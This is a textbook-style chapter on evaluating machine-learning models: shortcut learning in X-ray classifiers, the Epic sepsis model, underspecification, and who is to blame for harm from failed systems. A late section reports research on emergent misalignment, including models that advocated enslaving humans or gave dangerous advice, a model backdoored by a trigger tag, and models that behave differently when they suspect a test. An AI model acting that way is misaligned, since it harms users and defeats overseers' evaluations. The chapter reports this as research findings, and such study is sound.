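Both sides' figures also depend on police records. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80% of the offenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates are then 40% and 30%. A score calibrated to those records will rate people in the more heavily policed group a third higher for the same behaviour. Suresh and Guttag make this criticism of COMPAS. It used earlier arrests as an input, and ProPublica evaluated it against later arrests.

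### Choosing a threshold for the police

The British police faced a similar choice when setting the threshold for their face searches. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, and the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

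Tests can inform this choice but can't settle it, because it also depends on how many missed suspects are as bad as one innocent person appearing in an investigation, and on whether it matters that those innocent people would more often be Black women. The police also didn't know how many of the lost leads were correct, since nobody has published that number. In the laboratory, more than nine in ten of the right people were still identified when the threshold was raised to 0.90, which might suggest that most of the lost leads were wrong. But the volunteers' photographs were generally good, and blurred security-camera images may well produce low scores for the right person too.

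The Home Office says the system finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police use, if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or below, where the differences in false matches were large. The Home Office relies on trained staff to reject wrong candidates, and by November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. But in November 2026, police inspectors found that some investigators didn't know that a match was a lead and not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

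A more accurate algorithm makes the choice easier, just as perfect prediction is the exception in Kleinberg's proof. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) tested the planned replacement on the same volunteers. Within one range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned no false matches for any group. Differences between groups reappeared outside that range. At a strict setting, for example, the algorithm found 95.3% of the Black men but 90.2% of the Black women.

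The perfect result is encouraging, but it comes from the same photographs used to find the best thresholds, so they served as a validation set. The sample was also small. Even with no false matches among 60 Black women, as many as 5% of Black women could be prone to them at that setting. A stronger test would fix one threshold in advance and try it on new volunteers, with photographs as poor as those police usually have.

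## Patterns that hold in the collected data but not in use

The volunteers' photographs in the police tests were clearer than many of the images police search with. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is tested on and the cases it is used on. Distribution shift does the most damage when a model relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not in use.

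Suppose a developer collects scans in which a mark left by the scanner matches the diagnosis 95% of the time, while the visible signs of disease match it 85% of the time. On held-out scans from the same collection, a model that uses only the mark will be right 95% of the time, and one that uses only the signs 85%. At the next hospital, half the patients are ill and the mark is unrelated to disease, so the first model's accuracy falls to 50% while the second's stays at 85%. A developer who chose the model with the lower held-out error would have picked the wrong one, and a larger test set from the same collection would have increased their confidence in that choice.

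In this example, the held-out test correctly estimated error on scans from the first hospital. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. A developer who concludes that the model will do as well at another hospital has to assume that the same cues work there. The tester can't check that assumption with cases from the first hospital and needs data in which the cue no longer predicts the label. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation and found that researchers had only recently begun to study in depth whether results carry over from one dataset to another.

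### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept each patient's images together when dividing the data for training and testing, and stopped training when validation error stopped improving. A network trained on images from both institutions had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, meaning it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random one without it 93.1% of the time. Its AUC was 0.815 on images from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data.

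The training images came from two hospitals, Mount Sinai and NIH. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A second network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right on more than 99.9% of these images. One cue was a metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A pneumonia model could therefore score better on these images by rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk.

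It's possible to calculate how much this shortcut is worth. About 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai, and so did about 20% of the others. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and breaks ties at random, then

$$\text{AUC} = 0.92\times 0.80 + \tfrac12\,(0.92\times 0.20 + 0.08\times 0.80) = 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a ranking of this kind, which ignores everything in the image except where it came from.

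The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained on just one of the two. So it did no worse at Indiana than at either training hospital, and the combined score was misleading. Reporting the score for each hospital, as in disaggregated evaluation, would have exposed this shortcut without any outside data.

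That only works if somebody has recorded the variable behind the shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only afterwards that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers.

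To test whether differences in disease rates caused the problem, the researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on held-out images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
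| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The network scored higher on the held-out test when the hospital an image came from was a stronger predictor of pneumonia, but its scores on the Indiana images fell. That fall is less certain than the gap between the held-out and Indiana scores, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and each of its scores has a margin of error of about 0.09.

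This is not overfitting in the usual sense, because every score in the table comes from images kept out of training. More regularization might well leave the shortcut in place, since the shortcut also works on held-out images.

### COVID-19 models and cues that exist everywhere

Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington suspected that the networks were using a shortcut, because many of the training sets took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their non-COVID images from another. A network could label every image correctly just by learning to tell the collections apart. Scoring each collection separately, as one could with the pneumonia data, would not reveal this shortcut, because each collection contains only one kind of label and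 the network would make no mistakes on either.

They trained networks on data of this kind and tested them on held-out images and on a second dataset that stood in for new hospitals. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the networks still performed well on the held-out images, but their accuracy fell by half on the second dataset. Maps of the pixels that influenced the predictions highlighted text markers, image corners and the patient's position, as well as the lungs. The researchers then trained networks on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region and so seemed less likely to contain shortcuts. Those networks also did much worse on outside data. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), a separate study that compared COVID-19 images with pneumonia images from before the pandemic, reports consistent observations. DeGrave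 thought doctors were unlikely to have relied much on such models, since they usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

Testing a model at an outside hospital exposes a shortcut only if the link between the cue and the disease is different there. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. The tube often appears on X-rays of the condition, so a network may learn to detect tubes instead of collapsed lungs. It could pass a test at any hospital that treats the condition the same way, but miss untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. The test X-rays therefore have to come from the same stage of care, as well as the same place, as those the model will read in use.

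### The Epic sepsis model

The timing of predictions was central to the best-known dispute over a medical prediction model. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The software company Epic sells a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 or 20 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital then tested the model on 38,455 stays there and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified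 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis.

The two figures measure different things, so Michigan's different patients may not explain the whole drop. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The hospital used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

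In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model at one hospital depended heavily on which predictions they counted. With every prediction up to discharge included, its AUC was 0.87, higher than Epic's own figure. It fell to 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, no better than guessing, for those made before any sign that clinicians were treating it. Some of the fall may be because less information is available early on. But the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor already suspected sepsis. This is a form of leakage, and it makes the model look most accurate after doctors have started to act, when a warning is least useful.

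Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical use and published on its benefits (quoted in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Becker's Hospital Review). The model could help patients even with a low AUC, because an alert may prompt staff to look at a patient again. The AUC figures don't measure whether patients did better.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 visits to four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*,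 2026).

| Version | Where | Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own test | Up to when clinicians intervened | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–2019 | Before onset, by the hospital's definition | 0.63 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–2020 | All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–2020 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.65–0.84 |
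| 2 | Epic's own tests | Not stated | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Before the patient met the criteria | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Before any sign of treatment | 0.80–0.90 |
| 2 | Mass General Brigham, 2024 | Before onset, by three definitions | 0.85–0.94 |

The second version is clearly better. It beat the first at all four health systems, its results agree with Epic's figures, and its performance drops only slightly when the researchers limit the count to predictions made before treatment. The results also suggest that 0.63 was at the low end of the first version's range, since that version did considerably better at some of the other hospitals.

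All of these hospitals had tuned the model on their own earlier patients, so the studies show that it works on later patients at the same hospitals, but not how it would do at a hospital that skipped the tuning. False alarms also remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get far too many alerts or far too few.

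The mix of patients also affects the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC was 0.89 by the definition of sepsis used to train the model. But 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and hardly any of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. As with the pooled X-rays, part of the overall score came from telling two groups of patients apart, which is easier than finding the sick patients within either group.

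### Models that tie on the held-out test

A model can also learn a shortcut that gives it no advantage. Suppose the scanner mark and the signs of disease each agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time. A model that used the mark would then score the same on the held-out test as one that used the signs, and chance during training would determine which one the developer got.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out error. They repeatedly trained systems of the kind companies deploy for photographs, medical images, text and health records. Between runs they changed only arbitrary details, such as the random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the examples. The held-out scores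 stayed about the same, but scores on stress tests, which use cases chosen to probe a particular weakness, differed from run to run in every application. Harder conditions alone would not explain these differences, because they should have lowered every run's score by about the same amount.

Underspecification differs from cases in which the shortcut improves accuracy on the held-out test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin cancer model that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so a model that ignored the ink would have had a higher held-out error. With underspecification, a model without the shortcut does just as well on the held-out test, so the developer can choose it if another test identifies it.

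When a model passes a stress test, the hospital can apply the result only to that model. If the developer retrains it with the same code and data, the new version may have the same held-out score but rely on a different cue, so it needs the stress test again.

### Testing under other conditions

The most direct way to find patterns that hold only in the collected data is to test the model on whole sites or periods left out of training. A developer with data from five hospitals trains the model five times, each time on four hospitals, and tests it on the one left out. This is cross-validation with the data split by hospital. To test for changes over time, the developer trains on earlier years and tests on later ones. The number of hospitals limits how much the first test can show, because five hospitals are a sample of only five from all those that might buy the model, however many patients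 each has.

The developer then has to decide how to combine the results, since an average can hide one hospital where the model fails. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group has the lowest. If G is the set of groups and T_g the n_g test cases from group g, then

$$A_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{g\in G}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{(x,y)\in T_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x)=y],$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The groups can be hospitals, or combinations of a label and a suspected shortcut. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues used the second kind in 2020. They pasted pictures of birds onto new backgrounds so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. A standard network had an average accuracy of about 97%, but only 60% on its worst combination of bird and background.

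Worst-group accuracy tends to look too low when the groups are small, for the same reason that the best of many validation scores tends to look too high. If a model is right 90% of the time in each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test cases, its lowest group score will average about 85%.

Testers can also alter the inputs, for example by covering the left-or-right marker on an X-ray or copying it to another image, and check whether the predicted diagnosis stays the same. This requires no new labels or data from another hospital, but it only finds cues the tester has thought of. Maps like the ones in the COVID-19 study can suggest what to alter.

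Monitoring after release catches changes that nobody anticipated. Dutta and colleagues measured the sepsis model's accuracy each week and found no decline over almost six months. Their hospitals stored the model's scores without showing them to clinicians. Monitoring gets harder once clinicians see the alerts, because an alert may lead a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. One common definition of sepsis requires both orders, so an alert can contribute to the patient being labelled septic, and the alert then counts as correct. Wong and colleagues name this as a limitation of their study, although sepsis rates at their hospitals didn't change noticeably after the new version came into use.

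### Whether better scores carry over

All of this testing would matter less if the model with the best held-out score were also the best one elsewhere. For images, it often is. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's held-out accuracy with its accuracy under changed conditions, such as later satellite photographs or wildlife cameras in new places. In most cases the two accuracies followed a line,

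$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{old}}) + b,$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that gains close to 100% count for more. The constants a and b depend on the two datasets. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the new accuracies that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New conditions | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt test set | 0.995 |
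| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs from ImageNet with the same labels | 0.991 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored by the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models first trained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the same line related ordinary held-out accuracy to accuracy on other data for both modern networks and old methods such as nearest neighbours. Longer training or more data of the same kind moved a model along that line. This extends the earlier finding that the ranking of models barely changed on the rebuilt ImageNet test. A developer who improves held-out accuracy can therefore expect some improvement on other data too.

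The line doesn't remove the gap. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2022), extends the work to language. Question-answering models also lost similar amounts of accuracy on text from sources other than Wikipedia. Miller suspects that such losses come from the datasets and that better algorithms alone won't remove them. Drawing the line for a new hospital also requires testing at least a few models there, because a and b are unknown until then.

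A model's accuracy on data from familiar sources doesn't always predict its accuracy on data from a new one. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals, then tested them on samples from another hospital, which stained and photographed its tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs didn't remove this spread, so random seeds can't fully explain it. Varying the training images more aggressively reduced the spread but didn't eliminate it.

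The relationship can even reverse. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on new conditions fall as held-out accuracy rises. Roughly speaking, a model that memorises wrong labels has to use irrelevant details to do it, which may do little harm until those details change. The five pneumonia training sets show the same reversal, with the best held-out score next to the worst score at Indiana. (They aren't a strict counterexample to the line, because Miller and colleagues compared models trained on data from the same source.)

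The line is good evidence for everyday photographs, where the object usually contains enough information and no single cue reveals the source. It is much weaker evidence for medical data, where the equipment, the department and the doctor's suspicions all leave traces that predict the diagnosis. A hospital shouldn't rely on it in place of a local test.

### Learned goals and wider behaviour

The same problem affects systems that learn to act. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its parameters to collect more reward. In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new setting but pursues a goal the developer did not intend.

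In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game in which it earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. The agent learned to play well, including on new levels with the coin in the usual place. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward throughout training, so testing on more levels with the coin in its usual place could not have shown which of the two the agent had learned. Moving the coin in even a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much less common.

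Calling this a wrong "goal" is partly an interpretation, since the agent may have learned only a habit of moving right. Either way, an agent that skilfully does the wrong thing is dangerous because it can do a lot before anyone notices, whereas one that breaks down in a new setting usually fails visibly.

Language models can learn more from their training data than the developer intended. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. When they then asked it eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for example saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

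A held-out test on the training task would have missed the wider misalignment. The model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming requests, as the training data had taught it to, so a tester who looked only at code would have seen a narrow fault. The code alone doesn't explain the misalignment, which didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security.

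Follow-up work suggests that the effect isn't limited to one model. The version of the study that Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation. They found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that becoming misaligned in general fits the same training data more efficiently. Both solutions match the narrow data, so this looks like another case of underspecification, in which training happens to favour the worse outcome.

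Wider testing helps, but it can still miss behaviour that depends on a particular condition. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain tag appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers to the general questions less than 0.1% of the time without the tag and about half the time with it. Recent models also often infer that a prompt may be a test, so their behaviour in tests may not represent how they behave in use.

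## Whether developers are responsible for harm they did not intend

There is no sign that Epic wanted its sepsis model to miss patients, or that anyone designed the health-risk algorithm to pass over sick Black patients. Researchers in AI safety call such failures accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an accident as a case in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". In some accidents, the designer gave the system the wrong objective, or one that was impractical to check often. In others, the objective was right, but the system made bad decisions because of "insufficient or poorly curated training data or an insufficiently expressive model", which are the usual causes of overfitting, training-data bias and underfitting.

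Whether calling harm an accident excuses the developer depends on the definition of "accident". Amodei and colleagues (2016) count harm as accidental even when developers "are not careful about the learning process". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the word for harm that occurs despite developers' good intentions and reasonable safety practices. By that definition, an accident is hardly ever the developer's fault, but nobody can call a failure an accident until they know how careful the developer was. The 2016 definition is more useful here because it leaves the question of fault open.

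### Cause, blame, remedy and account

A developer can be responsible in several senses for a harm such as the death of a patient whom a hospital's model failed to flag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate the victim. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) separates liability from blame and from accountability.

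- The developer *caused* the death if the patient would have lived had the model worked properly. This requires that the staff relied on the model.
- The developer is *to blame* if it caused the death by doing something faulty, such as skipping an important test. Cooper and colleagues take this account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg.
- The developer *owes a remedy* if it has to compensate the family. Under a rule of strict liability, it may owe compensation even if it did nothing wrong.
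- The developer *owes an account* if somebody is entitled to make it explain and justify its decisions. That could be a regulator, a court or the family.

Someone can be responsible in one of these senses but not in another. A person who injures an attacker in self-defence causes harm without being to blame for it, and a company's director may have to account for an engineer's mistake. Most of the dispute about AI accidents concerns blame, which is the hardest to establish. A developer who isn't to blame may still have to remedy the harm or explain how it happened.

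### The argument from due care

The case for blaming developers who never meant any harm has four premises.

1. Overfitting, underfitting and training-data bias are failures of known kinds.
2. Tests that developers can afford would expose many of these failures before release.
3. It is careless to release a system that could seriously harm people without running those tests.
4. People who cause harm through carelessness are to blame for it, even if they didn't intend it.

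If all four are true, a developer can't excuse itself by saying it meant well. The argument covers only harm that the missing tests would have prevented. Skipping a test that would have found nothing is careless, but it causes no harm.

There is good evidence that the failures are of known kinds. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, examined 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 and found that they fell into a few recurring types, including poor testing and models that broke down under new conditions. The cases came from a database that journalists help to compile, so they show which kinds of failure occur but not how often. A developer doesn't have to foresee the exact failure. For example, a developer could know that a network trained on X-rays from two hospitals might learn to tell the hospitals apart, without predicting that a metal token on the images would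 reveal which hospital they came from.

What a developer could have foreseen depends on the date. Cooper and colleagues point out that as tools improve and norms change, an error once considered "inevitable" can come to count as sloppy. In 2023, a developer who fine-tuned a model to write code and tested it only on code could hardly have expected it to start giving dangerous advice on other subjects. Researchers reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025, and developers have had a much weaker excuse for missing it since then.

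The second premise is harder to assess, because there is always another test to run. Raji and colleagues cite the legal scholar Bryan Choi, who argues that since no amount of testing can guarantee that complex software is free of bugs, courts will struggle to say how much is enough. One rough answer is to compare the cost of a test with the harm it should prevent. If a model has a serious fault with probability p, the test would reveal the fault with probability d, and the fault would do harm worth H, then the test is worth its cost c if

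$$c < p \cdot d \cdot H.$$

Developers can estimate how much testing is enough, even though testing never proves a system safe. Suppose a test costs $200,000, the chance of a serious fault is 10%, the test finds half of such faults, and the harm would be $10 million. The test then prevents $500,000 of expected harm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a fault drops to about 5%, and a second, independent test of the same quality is worth about $263,000. A third is worth only about $135,000, less than it costs, so the developer can reasonably stop after two. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very uncertain. Developers also have a reason to underestimate the harm, because most of it falls on other people.

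Raji and colleagues reply to Choi that many failures are too basic for this problem to arise. Idaho, for example, used a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. According to a lawyer who challenged it, the state had to throw out two thirds of its records because of errors and data that made no sense, and it built the formula from the rest. Idaho didn't need to judge the exact value of one more test to see that such a formula required checking before it cut anybody's support.

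The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) notes that even an informative evaluation before release can miss failures that appear only in real use. Due care therefore includes watching how the system performs after release.

One objection to the third premise is that delay can also do harm. An untested cancer detector might be better than nothing in a region with no pathologist, but nobody can know that without an estimate of how often the detector is wrong. In an emergency, developers might reasonably release a system after less testing than usual, provided they tell users what they haven't checked.

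Engineers can be to blame for harm from a risk that never occurred to them, because people often control whether they find out about a risk. A driver who never has the brakes checked is to blame for a crash caused by worn brakes, even without knowing they were worn. This reasoning applies better to a company than to a junior engineer who had no training in testing and no power to delay the release.

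### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some learning machines do. People are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator by specifying in the operating manual what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine does what the manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else.

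A machine that keeps learning after its sale doesn't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines lifts that learn from the traffic in an office tower. They leave an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The operator did nothing to cause the delay. The manufacturer wrote a sound algorithm and couldn't have predicted what it would learn in that building. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so the mistake isn't a defect.

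Matthias thinks testing doesn't solve this problem. He considers the statistic that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, but says in a footnote that it doesn't rule out errors and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility.

Matthias is right about individual errors, since a developer usually can't know which patient a model will miss. But the developer also decides whether to release the model, and that decision should depend on how often the model fails and for whom, which tests can measure. Similarly, a drug company can't predict which patient will have a rare reaction, but people expect it to find out how common the reaction is. Matthias concedes in another footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual doesn't properly warn of the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, but the argument from due care is about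 this kind of responsibility.

The gap is also narrower for models that don't learn in use. The first sepsis model was a fixed formula, so testers could evaluate the same model that hospitals would later run, although the patients might differ. Matthias's argument is stronger for AI agents, which act in surroundings their developers never see. Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe agents that delete databases, advise patients and draft legal documents, and say that the main question is now who is accountable when agents make mistakes. But a developer can foresee that an agent with permission to delete databases may delete the wrong one, and can restrict that permission.

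A harder case is a model that fails exactly as often as its developer said it would. Cooper and colleagues imagine a cancer detector that is 94% accurate both in tests and in use. The engineers could excuse every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, and if the error rate rose, they could call that a bug. Cooper and colleagues object that the margin of error results from human decisions and is not a fixed property of the system.

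This objection is sound, but it doesn't make the developer blameworthy for every missed tumour. If the developer tested the model properly, published the error rate and had no better option at a reasonable cost, blame seems unjustified. The developer should still have to explain why 94% was good enough. Patients might also deserve compensation, and for some harms Cooper and colleagues favour strict liability for whoever is best placed to prevent them. That party, rather than the victim, would then bear the cost of bad luck and so have a strong reason to be careful.

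Tilley (2022), in *Just Strict Liability*, goes further and argues that strict liability identifies a wrong. On this view, the wrong is that people who let a machine take over work that involves care for others, such as driving, give up their ability to provide that care, even if the machine is efficient and low-risk. This view is hard to accept when the machine is safer than the person it replaces, and the case for compensating victims doesn't depend on it.

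### Many hands, bugs and blaming the computer

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it easier for people to avoid answering for harm. One of the best-known cases at the time was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries. Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability, and a paper she co-wrote with Cooper and colleagues applies them to machine learning.

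The most serious barrier is what Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Suppose one team at a company decides to predict medical costs because the data are easy to get. A second team trains an accurate model of costs, a third confirms that it predicts costs well, and the sales staff describe the score as a measure of medical need. Each team has done its job competently, but the mistake lies in how the teams' work fit together, which nobody was in charge of.

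It could well be unfair to blame any one of these people. But the company divided up the work and could have told somebody to check whether the score measured what customers thought it did. Cooper and colleagues recommend auditing each stage of development instead of only the finished system, so that investigators can trace a fault to its source. They consider this tracing technically difficult but possible.

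A second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as hazards that nobody can prevent. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible because every useful model makes some mistakes, but a particular mistake may still have been avoidable. If a model's error on new patients is far above the error the developer reported, the cause may be overfitting, leakage or a change in the patients, and a developer can test for all of these.

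People also blame the computer itself. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helps cause the death but intends nothing. Saying "the algorithm decided" leaves out the people who chose the data, the label and the threshold.

The last barrier is that companies claim strong ownership of their software while disclaiming liability for what it does. They may also use trade secrecy to stop outsiders from examining it. When people in Idaho asked how the state had calculated their support, officials first told the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the formula was a trade secret, and its flaws came to light only after a court ordered its disclosure. A developer that prevents others from testing a system takes on more of the responsibility for testing it, because it can't reasonably blame them for missing a fault.

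### Whether the deployer is responsible instead

The deployer is the organisation that puts a model to use, such as a hospital or a police force. Developers can fairly say that they don't control what deployers do, including which photographs police use in a facial recognition search. Raji and colleagues cite a report that police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their searches in one year, which made false matches much more likely.

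Deployers can also fail to check results that look implausible. After journalists found cheating in English tests for foreign students in the UK, the testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken tests for others. It labelled 58% of 58,459 tests "invalid" and another 39% "questionable". The Home Office didn't have the expertise to check these results and didn't ask an independent expert at that stage, but it began cancelling visas. Experts later disagreed about whether the error rate was closer to 1% or 30%. The Home Office was responsible for acting on unchecked accusations, even if ETS was also at fault.

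But developers influence how people use their products. In 2018, the ACLU used Amazon's facial recognition service at its default setting to compare photographs of members of the US Congress with police mugshots. The service wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the service with thresholds of 80% or 85%, the advice to raise them was buried in manuals, and at least one police customer didn't know about it.

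On Matthias's own account, a manual transfers responsibility to the operator only if it lets the operator predict what the machine will do, and this counts against Amazon. If a developer expects most customers to keep the default setting, it should test the product at that setting and make sure that setting is safe. Where misuse is easy to foresee, the developer can add warnings or make the program reject unsuitable images. A deployer who ignores a clear warning then bears much more of the blame.

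### Whether society is responsible for biased data

The developers of the health-risk algorithm didn't create unequal access to medical care. Their model predicted costs accurately for both Black and white patients, so one could argue that its predictions only reflected a fact about American healthcare. On this view, engineers who adjust a model's output to make it fairer are replacing the facts with their own politics, and inequality is a problem for governments to solve.

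*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), the study by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan that exposed the bias, shows that the data did not determine the result, so this defence fails. The researchers built three new models that differed only in the label they were trained to predict. They used two thirds of the hospital's data for training, without race as an input, and the remaining third for testing. The results below are for the 3% of patients with the highest scores and come from the full paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

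| What the model predicted | Share of all costs from the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 26.7% |

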